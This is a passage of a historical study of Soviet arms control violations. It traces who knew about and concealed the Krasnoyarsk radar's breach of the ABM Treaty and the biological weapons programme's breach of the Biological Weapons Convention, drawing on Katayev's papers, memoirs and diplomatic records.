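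The other uncertainty is how many of Ustinov's colleagues knew. The government approved the plan, but neither Votintsev nor the quoted passage from Savel'yev and Detinov says that the treaty objection reached Brezhnev, Gromyko or Andropov. The Politburo Akhromeyev remembered was unlikely to question one radar in a programme of this size, and the diplomats Dobrynin described knew too little about Soviet weapons to question it themselves. (Krepon cites Dobrynin's memoirs on a different subject, the generals' anger at Gorbachev's later concessions on medium-range missiles, which Krepon thinks may help to explain the 9M729.) As a member of the arms control working group, Kornienko was perhaps the diplomat most likely to have heard about the radar.

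If the papers sent to other ministries called the station OS-3, even a careful reader at the Foreign Ministry might have taken it for a satellite tracker, which the treaty allowed. The General Staff's label would then have misled Soviet diplomats before it misled any Americans, and the siting decision would have involved some concealment from the people who had to defend it. This is only a possibility, since neither memoir shows what the other ministries read.

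The officers who did understand the problem had no one to take it to. They would normally have raised it through the Air Defence Forces with the Defence Minister, but he had just threatened to dismiss them. He also chaired the commission that could have weighed the treaty against the cost of building in the Arctic.

Knowing tolerance therefore better describes how the violation began. According to Votintsev, Ustinov and Ogarkov heard that the site broke the treaty but chose it anyway, because it was easier to build on and they could say the radar was for tracking satellites. The decision came from near the very top of the Soviet state. An American protest to the Politburo in 1979 would have reached at least one man who could have moved the radar, but he had also insisted on putting it there.

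## Party documents on the handling of the Krasnoyarsk dispute

Ustinov died in December 1984, before the radar was finished. Gorbachev became General Secretary three months later, and in the summer of 1985 Shevardnadze replaced Gromyko as foreign minister. Neither Gorbachev nor Shevardnadze had chosen the site, but their government kept building there until October 1987, told the Americans that the station would track satellites, and then tried to get something in return for dismantling it. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the country's leaders had needed time to learn the whole truth. Much of the evidence for and against this claim comes from Katayev's files.

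### How Katayev's papers survived

Katayev joined the Central Committee's defence department in 1974 and helped to organise the Five. For nearly two decades he filled notebooks with missile data and notes on negotiations, and collected thousands of pages of documents. In *The Kataev Archive* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis reports that Katayev deposited half of his archive at the Hoover Institution. David Hoffman, a former Moscow bureau chief of the Washington Post, arranged for the other half to leave Russia. Porfirenko dates Hoover's acquisition of the papers to 2002, the year after Katayev died. Hoffman, who drew on them for his book *The Dead Hand*, warned that they were not comprehensive or systematic and that some were only fragments or drafts.

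The gaps exist partly because Katayev specialised in submarine missiles and had little reason to keep papers about a radar until the Americans made it a problem for the negotiators. His file on Krasnoyarsk covers 1986 to 1990, and his minutes of the Big Five's meetings begin in 1987, so they are unlikely to show who approved the site in 1979 or what Gromyko heard about it. More may turn up, since five of the twenty boxes have no description. The collection also includes an undated taped interview with Kornienko and a computer file named RADAR2.TXT.

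The file on the radar contains a letter that Reagan wrote to Gorbachev about the station on 12 August 1986. After that summer, Gorbachev could not have thought the complaint was a technical dispute between delegations.

### Katayev's note of December 1986

In November 1986 Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, gave a speech in San Francisco about Soviet missile defences and treaty violations. Katayev (1986) went through it point by point in a reference note dated 24 December. He agreed with Gates about Krasnoyarsk, writing that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced the interior of the country to cover the north-eastern direction from which missiles might come. He added that the Americans disputed Moscow's explanations about monitoring space.

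By writing that the antenna covered a missile-threat direction, Katayev acknowledged that the station was for early warning. This conceded more than the radar's location and orientation, which anyone could see in a satellite photograph, because the Soviet defence relied on the exemption for space-tracking radars and so on the station's purpose. In the published passages he did not call the space explanation false, but a reader of the note would have seen that this explanation left out the radar's main job.

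That reader is much harder to identify. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, writes that Katayev prepared such papers for his superiors in the defence department. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, has posted only two passages of the note, with no addressee or distribution list. Above the department, the most likely recipient was Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the military industry, whom Katayev served as one of two deputies. Katayev also met Foreign Ministry officials in the Five, so he had chances to tell them about the note, but no known document shows that he did. He might well have hesitated to give the ministry a paper in which his own department admitted a breach.

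Soviet policy did not change, whoever read the note. Porfirenko lists a Central Committee resolution of 20 April 1987, filed with proposals on how to dismiss American accusations about the ABM Treaty and SALT II, the 1979 agreement on strategic arms. Krasnoyarsk was the main American complaint under the ABM Treaty, so the proposals very probably dealt with it. By then the defence department had held Katayev's answer to the Krasnoyarsk accusation for four months.

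### Velikhov's visitors and Gorbachev's moratorium

Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, thought secrecy was doing the Soviet Union more harm than good. In February 1987 he proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan where the Pentagon claimed the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites. Central Committee staff objected that the visitors would quickly notice how old the equipment was, and the Committee turned him down.

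Seven months later he obtained permission for a bolder tour. In early September he took several members of the US Congress, journalists, and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to the Krasnoyarsk radar. According to Hoffman, they took more than 1,000 photographs and an hour of video, and nobody tried to stop them. Hoffman does not say who gave permission, but somebody at or near the top must have agreed, because the officers in charge of a secret site would hardly have admitted foreign politicians on a physicist's word. The leaders were evidently no longer trying to hide the building, although they still maintained their account of what it was for.

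Velikhov himself put little effort into defending the space-tracking explanation. According to a State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, when the American negotiator Paul Nitze objected that the radar's characteristics did not fit it, Velikhov replied that this, too, could be discussed. He suggested that both governments accept Krasnoyarsk along with Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, where the United States was replacing old warning radars with more powerful ones. Moscow argued that these replacements broke the treaty because they were outside American territory. Washington answered that it was modernising stations older than the treaty.

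On 23 October 1987 Gorbachev told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that construction at Krasnoyarsk would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept only dismantling. (The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, from 1989, dates the halt to October 1988, a year later than Hoffman does.) The moratorium is good evidence that Gorbachev had the power to stop the work, because he announced it without waiting for any American concession and no ministry is known to have defied him. He could presumably have done the same in 1985 or 1986.

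### The bargaining memo of November 1987

Four weeks later six senior officials signed a memorandum for the coming summit in Washington, which the National Security Archive published in English as *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. The signatories were:

- Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member for the military industry
- Viktor Chebrikov, the chairman of the KGB
- Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister
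- Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister
- Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador, by then a Central Committee secretary
- Yuri Maslyukov, the chairman of the VPK

They began by complaining that the United States kept accusing Moscow over Krasnoyarsk and had rejected every Soviet explanation and proposal. They then accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its new radar at Thule, which was already operating, and another at Fylingdales, where work had begun.

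The six described three possible bargains. In the first, which Moscow had already proposed, both sides would mothball the disputed radars, Krasnoyarsk for the Soviets and Thule and Fylingdales for the Americans, and drop their claims. In the second, Moscow would extend its halt at Krasnoyarsk beyond a year if the Americans took similar measures in Britain and agreed to discuss their own radars. In the third, a last resort, the Soviet Union would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries gave up for ten years their right to withdraw from the ABM Treaty.

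The third bargain would have been a very good one for Moscow. Gorbachev had been trying to keep the United States in the treaty because it restricted Reagan's missile defence programme. The officials were proposing to secure a ten-year American commitment in exchange for a radar that was unfinished, that the Americans would never accept and that Katayev had already described as a breach.

The rest of the memo is a little ambiguous. The six wrote that "all other" American accusations were biased and contrary to reality, including the claims that Moscow was preparing a nationwide missile defence and deploying mobile missile-defence radars. They did not write that the Krasnoyarsk accusation was false, or that the station was a satellite tracker. This could be discretion among people who knew the truth. But they may only have meant that the remaining accusations were as baseless as the Krasnoyarsk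 one, and "other" is a single word in a translation. They also put "violations" in quotation marks in the title.

The six enclosed a draft Central Committee resolution with their paper, and Porfirenko's catalogue lists a resolution on the subject under the same date, 21 November. Either the leadership approved the paper at once or Katayev filed the draft as a resolution. Either way, the policy that followed was very close to what the six had recommended.

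### From the last resort to a free concession

Within eight months, Moscow had publicly offered its last resort. In July 1988 Viktor Karpov, the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, told reporters that Moscow would verifiably dismantle the radar if the United States agreed to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The Americans refused to make concessions in return for Soviet compliance. In August, at a treaty review meeting in Geneva, Soviet delegates refused to dismantle the station on American terms. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that Washington was considering whether to declare a "material breach", a legal step that would have allowed it to abandon the treaty.

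Gorbachev then tried to save the radar by changing its use. Speaking in Krasnoyarsk in September, he offered it as the basis for an international space research centre. When Shevardnadze met Shultz that month, he defended this idea and said that the offer to dismantle the radar in exchange for a period without withdrawal still stood. According to the State Department's record, he added that it would be a pity to take the radar down because it could serve peaceful purposes.

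According to a State Department memorandum written for Shultz after the talks, Shevardnadze also suggested that experts take an inventory of the station, dismantle whatever was incompatible with the treaty and leave the rest standing. "Incompatible" may have been the American note-taker's word, but Shevardnadze was still proposing to remove the parts of the radar that the treaty did not allow. That is difficult to reconcile with a sincere belief that it was a lawful satellite tracker. His ministry also kept pressing for the space centre. At breakfast in New York on 27 September, Karpov asked William Burns, the head of the American arms control agency, whether Washington had considered the idea. Burns replied that the Americans mainly wanted the radars gone, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1988).

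In October the government's spokesman, Gennady Gerasimov, announced that the Soviet Academy of Sciences would take over the station. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* noted that he still did not publicly acknowledge a violation. A West European ambassador told the newspaper that the dispute had become a matter of saving face. Gerasimov also offered to destroy parts of two smaller radars that the Soviet Union had moved from a missile test range to Moscow and to Gomel in Belorussia. A year earlier, the six had called an American complaint about "mobile" radars baseless, and these were probably the same radars.

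The Soviet position changed in September 1989, when Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the station without conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker the same in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. At that meeting he also dropped the Soviet demand that a strategic arms treaty depend on an American promise to stay in the ABM Treaty, according to the State Department. Moscow had hoped to get that promise in return for dismantling the radar.

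The Central Committee adopted its resolution on dismantling the radar only on 20 March 1990, and work had begun by the end of May. Porfirenko also lists a Politburo request of April 1990 about choosing a site in the east of the country for a new warning radar. The leaders apparently still wanted the coverage, as one would expect if early warning had been the radar's purpose.

### Shevardnadze's claim not to have known

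On 23 October 1989, Shevardnadze admitted to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that the Krasnoyarsk radar station, as big as an Egyptian pyramid, had openly violated the treaty. He said the country's leaders had needed a while to learn "the whole truth" about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*. The reporter took him to be implying that the military had misled civilian leaders about the radar's purpose and capability. The Harvard Crimson (1989) reported that, by his account, Gorbachev's government had needed four years to determine that the radar's location broke the treaty.

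Hoffman calls this claim dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum two years before. The signature is weaker evidence than Hoffman suggests. It proves that Shevardnadze knew about the dispute in detail and had considered giving up the radar, but not that anyone had told him what Katayev told the defence department, since the six described the violation as an American accusation. Shevardnadze could have considered giving up the radar to end the dispute even if he believed it was lawful.

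Later evidence makes the claim harder to believe. It could not have taken four years to establish the location, because the Americans complained about it from the start and Velikhov's visitors photographed the site in 1987. Only the purpose could have remained hidden. But by September 1988 Shevardnadze was suggesting an inventory of the parts that the treaty did not allow, and he would have had no reason to do that if he still accepted the military's explanation. He had probably learned the essential facts at least a year before his speech.

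The claim is more plausible for Shevardnadze's first two years in office. When he signed the memo with Yazov and Maslyukov, the Defence Ministry and the VPK had the technical facts, but his own ministry may not have. If Dobrynin was right about how little Soviet diplomats knew of their country's weapons, Shevardnadze could have repeated the satellite story in good faith for some time.

The speech is also weak evidence that anyone lied to Shevardnadze about the radar. In the same address he said that he and Gorbachev had learned of the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan from radio and newspaper reports. In the published excerpts from his *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet* (1989), he explains that a few people had made that decision behind the Party's back. This was a reasonable excuse for Afghanistan, because in 1979 he was only a candidate member of the Politburo, but he had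 been foreign minister throughout the period in question for the radar. He half admitted the difficulty when he told the deputies that "we should have become interested in who made the decision" to build it, which suggests that he had not asked, rather than that he had asked and received false answers.

The best explanation for the continued work is therefore that senior officials knowingly tolerated it. Katayev's superiors had a written concession by December 1986 at the latest, yet construction continued for ten more months. Gorbachev and Shevardnadze may not have seen that paper, but they had Reagan's letter and the authority to demand an answer. There is no sign that they pressed for one before the radar began to obstruct the agreements they wanted.

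The satellite cover story began in the Defence Ministry. It may at first have deceived Soviet diplomats as well as Americans, which would be concealment from superiors, but the only direct support for this is Shevardnadze's own speech. From late 1987 the leadership managed the denial itself and tried to trade the radar for a political gain. Some of the six may still have half believed the story when they signed, but it is not credible that Shevardnadze still did by the autumn of 1988. The central leadership chose not to admit the breach for another year, although it had not made the decision to commit it.

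## Documents and insider accounts of the biological weapons programme

Zaikov, Shevardnadze and Yazov, three of the six men who signed the bargaining memo on the radar, were also helping to hide a much larger breach, the biological weapons programme. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses Katayev's papers to show that they knew about the concealment and discussed how to continue it. By then the programme had been violating the BWC for well over a decade.

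The papers begin late in the programme's history, and evidence on the earlier decisions is much thinner. Russia still keeps the programme's records closed. Hines's interviews do not help, because the word "biological" does not appear in the two volumes of the Pentagon version, as Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The retired generals and designers may have known nothing about the programme, since the state classified it more strictly than its nuclear weapons, or they may have kept quiet.

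Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from scientists. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, an American arms control researcher, interviewed many of them for their 2012 history of it. But the scientists worked for Biopreparat, and even its managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership had made its decisions.

### The scientists' memorandum

The Soviet armed forces had worked on germ weapons since 1928, and by the late 1960s the work was going badly. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who later held a senior post in the programme, said the military command had considered closing it down. Many generals believed that nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and had kept genetics out of teaching and research until 1964.

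Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in his mid-thirties, advised both the Politburo and the VPK. In 1970 or early 1971 he sent the Central Committee a memorandum on using the new techniques of genetic engineering to make biological weapons. Leitenberg names three other scientists behind it, Aleksandr Baev, Georgy Skryabin and Viktor Zhdanov. They argued that the new techniques could produce advances that the old method of breeding useful mutants of natural microbes had not. The work would need a long commitment and a great deal of money, as the Soviet atomic bomb had.

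This account of the memorandum comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who described it to the British after he defected to them in 1989. He had never read the memorandum, but friends at the Academy had told him what was in it.

Leitenberg considers the scientists' motive parochial, since they were competing for resources and wanted to do molecular genetics. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure the remark is genuine. However, several scientists told him and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and money for the researchers he favoured. His own institute was later one of five Academy institutes that did the work. Makarov had asked Ustinov to buy extra missiles for much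 the same reason, although those missiles were legal.

### Approval as the treaty took shape

Zilinskas credits the programme's expansion to Ovchinnikov and to Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had directed germ warfare for the General Staff since the 1950s (not the Leonid Smirnov who chaired the VPK). Ovchinnikov had access to Brezhnev, and Smirnov could lobby the generals. In Zilinskas's reconstruction, Brezhnev let it be known that he favoured the new biology, and officials then did what was necessary without questioning it. The government issued a top-secret edict in 1971 that gave priority to military biotechnology and set up Biopreparat. A second edict, in 1974, promoted the same science in medicine, farming and industry.

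Zilinskas is not quite consistent about who made the decision. At one point he reasons that the Politburo left it to the Defence Ministry and its General Staff, but later he writes that the Politburo decided. Both are inferences, because no outsider has seen a record of the discussion. In both versions, Brezhnev approved of the expansion.

The two historians also disagree about the armed forces' attitude to the new programme. Zilinskas thinks there was probably no opposition in the General Staff or the VPK. Leitenberg finds that the Defence Ministry was unenthusiastic and partly carried on with its older methods. Leitenberg seems to be right. Zilinskas himself describes a group in the ministry that saw no use for biological weapons, and every agent the armed forces stockpiled came from the older work. The engineered strains were ready only around 1990, which may just mean that the science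 was slow, but it doesn't suggest that the generals were impatient for a new weapon.

The leaders' knowledge of the treaty is easier to establish. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, and Britain had proposed a separate convention on biological weapons. Moscow opposed the convention until 1971, then accepted it in the same year that it issued the secret edict. American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for verification. When Moscow ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

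Nobody has produced a document in which an official warned Brezhnev that the programme would break the convention, but he hardly needed the warning. The BWC defines a violation by purpose, and a leader who approves a weapons programme knows its purpose. The scientists also had links to the people who handled arms control. Pasechnik was certain that Ovchinnikov had first obtained the support of Keldysh, then president of the Academy and a member of the Big Five, the arms control commission. There is no evidence that the commission ever discussed biological weapons, but at least one of its members probably knew of the plan.

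The best defence of the Soviet leaders is that they thought the Americans were cheating. Before Nixon's announcement, American intelligence fed Moscow false documents about American work on chemical and biological agents. Afterwards, it used the same channels to suggest that a secret offensive programme continued. The operation did not end until mid-1971. Soviet officials who visited former American laboratories in 1972 were visibly unimpressed, and KGB officers later told Soviet scientists that they were only keeping up with the United States.

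However, Leitenberg found no trace of the American deception in the available Politburo papers or in any account of the memorandum. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, even if they did not tell their subordinates. Leitenberg also cites the testimony of Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, that Gromyko and the Defence Ministry approached the treaty cynically. Even a leader who believed the Americans were cheating would have known that the Soviet Union was also violating the treaty.

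The central leadership approved the biological weapons programme, whose whole aim was to make weapons that the leadership was about to renounce. The idea came from scientists who wanted laboratories, and the service that would use the weapons was not very keen. Unlike Ustinov's radar, which he could have built lawfully at a higher price, a germ weapon had no lawful version.

### Biopreparat and its cover

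Biopreparat was nominally a state enterprise for medicines and vaccines, but it answered to the Fifteenth Directorate, the military department in charge of biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a military doctor, was its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992 and then left for the United States. According to his insider account, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Biopreparat had more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Alibek was a colonel but never wore his uniform, and he carried two internal passports, one identifying him as an officer and the other as a civilian scientist.

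The institutes explained their work differently to each audience. They told local people that they did civilian research, which was true of about 15 per cent of their work. Staff with some clearance were told that they were working on defence against germ attack, which the convention allows. Only people with a special "F" clearance were officially told that the purpose was offensive. About 30 of the 4,200 staff at Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, had this clearance. Domaradskij thought the secrecy fooled nobody, since even a new recruit could see what the work was for. That is plausible for laboratory staff, who were trying to make plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics, but a diplomat in Moscow would have had no such clue.

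Officials separated knowledge of the Biological Weapons Convention from knowledge of the weapons work. Scientists at the Defence Ministry's institutes learned about the convention and heard the claim that the Americans were breaking it. Scientists at Biopreparat later said that nobody had told them about the convention. Pravda reported in 1975 that it had taken effect, but did not print the articles that banned the weapons and required their destruction. Central Committee papers called biological weapons "special problems", so a reader without the right clearance might not have understood what the papers were about.

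The programme still needed regular approval from bodies above Biopreparat after 1972. According to Alibek, the VPK's last five-year plan for it listed nearly 300 projects, and a separate directorate of the VPK followed each one until the Defence Ministry, "the Customer", took delivery. Zilinskas and Leitenberg conclude that the VPK was crucial to the programme's survival. A recent director of Ovchinnikov's old institute said that the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers had issued joint decrees on the work in 1973, 1981 and 1985. He called the subject "biosecurity" and was praising his predecessor, so he had no reason to invent the decrees.

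### The accident at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in the Urals city of Sverdlovsk, and killed at least 68 people. Wampler and Blanton (2001) write in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent of the production plant. When reports reached the West, Moscow blamed tainted meat.

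The Soviet story seemed credible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and had killed animals there. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their version at scientific meetings in the United States, where Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, found it plausible. He changed his mind only after visiting Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, and nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

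Boris Yeltsin was the local Party chief in 1979. In a 1992 interview he said he had gone to see Andropov, who telephoned Ustinov and ordered the production facilities scrapped. Yeltsin believed this had happened, and learned later that the laboratories had moved to another region. He said he had kept silent for so long because nobody had asked him. Production did move to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where the new plant could have made some 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days.

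The story suits Yeltsin, and he probably did not hear the whole telephone call, so the order to scrap the plant may be an embellishment. But he had no need to involve Andropov and Ustinov if he only wanted to blame the army, and American intelligence had independently noticed Ustinov's visit to the city that spring. At least two of the three men who ran Soviet defence policy therefore very likely knew in 1979, four years after the treaty took effect, that the army was producing large amounts of anthrax, yet production continued elsewhere.

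### Weapons without a clear use

Leitenberg nevertheless suggests the programme may have been a case of weapons acquisition "run amok", with an enormous research establishment and factories that could produce tons of agent in wartime, but rather little to deliver it with. The Soviet Union had a 500-kilogram cluster bomb with 108 bomblets, whose design seems to have come from published American documents, and spray tanks for about twenty ageing Il-28 bombers. In his view, the Fifteenth Directorate, the VPK and two or three Central Committee officials set policy, and nobody supervised them.

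Alibek describes a far more purposeful programme. Late in the winter of 1988, he writes, the head of the Fifteenth Directorate, General Vladimir Lebedinsky, told him that a decision had been made at the highest levels to arm SS-18 missiles with germs. Alibek had to work out how long the preparations would take. He estimated ten to fourteen days for ten warheads, which needed at least 400 kilograms of dry anthrax. New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and Chicago were mentioned as targets at later meetings.

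Leitenberg rejects the claim that the Soviet Union had such a missile. Alibek had not mentioned it when American officials questioned him after his escape, and American intelligence does not believe it existed. Leitenberg also disputes the date, because work on a biological warhead for the SS-18 began in the 1970s, not in 1988, and then stalled. The meeting may still have taken place, but Alibek's evidence that the leadership made the decision is what Lebedinsky told him. Lebedinsky had good reason to invoke the leadership when he wanted something done quickly.

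Pasechnik is the more cautious witness of the two, at least on the programme's origins, where he said which parts he knew only from friends. The two men's accounts support each other on Biopreparat's scale and military purpose. Neither could say with authority whom the weapons were meant to be used against. Many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named China, but Leitenberg thinks the bombers' range points to Europe. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' notice of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, lists motive and target among the questions that remain open.

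"Run amok" is a fair description of a programme that grew well beyond any known military plan, and it fits what Hines heard about missiles. It is misleading if it suggests that the programme escaped the leadership's control. Brezhnev favoured its expansion, the government issued repeated decrees, and Ustinov knew what had happened at Sverdlovsk. Institutional momentum explains why the programme grew so large, but it existed because the leaders authorised it. As far as anyone can tell, they then took little interest in how many weapons there were or what they were for.

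### A deadline that kept moving

Leitenberg was surprised to find that the Politburo was discussing the programme by November 1986. The Soviet Union was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, which would probably bring foreign inspectors into its factories, where they might find anthrax while looking for nerve gas. The Politburo set a timetable of about eighteen months to destroy the stocks and dismantle the lines that filled the bomblets.

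The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat then repeatedly asked for more time, pushing the deadline into 1990. Advanced research and production continued, and officials expected production to go on until mid-1991. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union told the other parties to the convention each year that all its work was defensive.

The reason for the timetable suggests that Gorbachev's Politburo wanted to hide the programme from inspectors rather than end it. The leaders acted when inspections became likely, and they ordered the removal of what an inspector would recognise most easily. They did not order an end to the research, which compliance with the BWC would also have required. The evidence could also mean that the Politburo tried to end the programme and the military obstructed it. On either reading, the leaders knew that stocks existed and accepted repeated delays, so at best they knowingly tolerated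 the violation.

### Yazov against the Foreign Ministry

Pasechnik defected in late October 1989, and officials in Moscow realised that he would tell the British a good deal. On 19 December one of them drafted a note on the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which Katayev kept. The official wrote that a high-level discussion had ended in a decision to keep attributing the outbreak to natural causes, although he hinted that the military compound might have been involved.

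On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent fifteen people a draft Central Committee resolution that proposed slightly more openness. Moscow would tell the West that the accident at Sverdlovsk was under investigation, and would exchange some information with the Americans about biological matters. Yazov objected on 10 January, writing that no accident had occurred at the compound. He also wrote that an exchange with the Americans was out of the question, because it would contradict all of Moscow's statements that it had never had biological weapons.

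The ministry gave way the next day. Viktor Karpov, by then a deputy foreign minister, had publicly offered in 1988 to trade away the radar. He called the passage "unfortunate ambiguous wording" and removed it. Two Central Committee officials complained that he should never have circulated the draft and had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. One of them, Katayev, had conceded the American case on Krasnoyarsk in a note three years earlier.

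Both objections suggest that there was something to hide. Karpov could not have disclosed anything if there had been nothing to disclose, and Yazov did not argue that an exchange would prove the Soviet claims true. Shevardnadze had been able to admit the radar violation only three months earlier, but his ministry lost the argument over biological weapons within a day, even though the proposal would have required admitting almost nothing.

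### The protest and Zaikov's letter

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors, Sir Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest to Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, Shevardnadze's first deputy. They told him that their governments had information about a large secret biological weapons programme, and he took detailed notes.

Gorbachev asked Zaikov for an explanation, and on 15 May Zaikov sent a letter to him and Shevardnadze. He acknowledged that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had developed twelve "recipes", meaning agents prepared for use as weapons, along with the means of delivering them. Hoffman finds his account very selective, and Leitenberg says that it contained disinformation and claimed that the Americans were doing the same. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other, to their president and to the world.

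Zaikov also helped decide what the foreign minister would tell the Americans. According to the minutes of the Party Central Committee's Politburo (CC CPSU Politburo, 1990), on the same day he joined Shevardnadze, Yazov, the KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov and Gorbachev's adviser Aleksandr Yakovlev in recommending directives for the coming talks with Baker, and the Politburo approved them on 16 May.

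Two days after Zaikov wrote to Shevardnadze, Baker and Shevardnadze drove out of Moscow to see the monastery at Zagorsk, with only their interpreters in the car. The Defence Ministry's institute for weapons made from viruses stood near the town. Baker raised the biological weapons programme and handed over a short paper on what Washington knew. Shevardnadze answered that he didn't think it could be so, but that he would check. Baker later told PBS that he had "a vague recollection" of this conversation and thought such talks had begun in late 1990 or early 1991. Hoffman's chronology places the drive in May, and the date matters because it puts Shevardnadze's answer so soon after Zaikov's letter.

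In July Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper, and Shevardnadze was due to reply at their next meeting, in Siberia. On 27 and 30 July a group of officials met in Zaikov's office to write the reply. Zaikov, who presided, was the Politburo member responsible for the military industry, and the charge was against that industry.

The draft *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990) survives, as do the talking points he used on 1 August, *Biological weapons*. Both include the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Both also deny that any activity "at present" or "at the present time" breached the convention, but this denial does not cover earlier activity. In the final version, the officials added that the leadership had taken special decisions and had instructed the authorities to ensure rigorous compliance. This addition might have led an attentive American to doubt that the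 country had always complied.

The Defence Ministry was destroying its stocks and its filling machines in these years, so someone in Zaikov's office may have told himself that the sentence about weapons was nearly true. But the denial of any forbidden activity was false, since research and production continued.

Shevardnadze also offered visits to any biological facility on the American list. After long negotiations, British and American experts toured several sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. The KGB later said that officials had destroyed the papers needed to establish what had happened at Sverdlovsk, under a Council of Ministers resolution of 4 December 1990, the month before the visits.

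By this stage the diplomats knew about the programme. Alibek recalled taking Karpov a reply that the VPK and Biopreparat had written to the ambassadors' protest. Karpov told him that he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and that nothing in the reply was true. In his memoirs Shevardnadze alluded to "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here" that might have made Baker doubt his honesty. He may have had to struggle for details, as Leitenberg suggests, but by August he knew enough to recognise the lie.

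### What Gorbachev knew

Hoffman writes that Gorbachev's role before May 1990 is unclear, and that Zaikov's letter proves only that Gorbachev received some details on 15 May. But at a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, Hoffman said that in the months that followed Gorbachev "certainly knew many of the details", and asked why Gorbachev had not done more.

Leitenberg dates Gorbachev's knowledge earlier, because Gorbachev led the Politburo that set the timetable in 1986. He also reports a claim that only four people knew everything: Gorbachev, Yazov, Zaikov and Kryuchkov. That claim is hard to reconcile with Zaikov's letter to Gorbachev. If Gorbachev already knew everything, he would have had little reason to ask Zaikov for an explanation, and Zaikov little reason to mislead him, unless both wanted a harmless version on file.

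The truth is probably between the two. Gorbachev knew that his country had biological weapons, because his Politburo ordered their destruction in 1986. He may not have known how much research Biopreparat was doing or how far the destruction had fallen behind schedule, and the officials who could have told him were the ones asking for the extensions. Leitenberg concludes that, in general, a secret agency with the power to make its own decisions will lie to the rest of the government, including the two or three politicians above it, and the letter supports him. But officials can only mislead a leader for long if he relies on them alone, and from the summer of 1990 Gorbachev also had the Western account, which he discussed privately with President Bush at Camp David on 2 June.

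He first told Western leaders that he did not know and would find out. Later he told them that the Soviet Union had no such weapons and that he had heard the Americans did, which was also Zaikov's position.

Leitenberg explains Gorbachev's inaction by his political weakness. In 1990 and 1991 Gorbachev was dealing with German reunification, the Baltic republics' moves towards independence, food shortages and Yeltsin's challenge, and he came to depend on the KGB and the army. The British and American governments did not want to weaken him further, so they kept their complaints private. This reasonably explains those two years, but not 1986 to 1989, when he was strong enough to stop work on the radar and give up thousands of missiles and tanks over his generals' objections. The biological programme mattered much less to the army than these did. He seems to have judged that admitting to the programme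 would do him more harm abroad than hiding it, at least once Pasechnik had left him unable to tell the truth without admitting to it. From May 1990 the concealment was a decision of the central leadership, even though the officials who carried it out were also concealing things from Gorbachev.

### Yeltsin and the same officials

Yeltsin had good reason to end the programme. He had been in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, he believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about it, and he could blame the Communists. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were correct. In April he banned the work by decree. In May he said in an interview that some of his experts had done everything they could to hide the truth from him, but that he had caught them and found two test sites.

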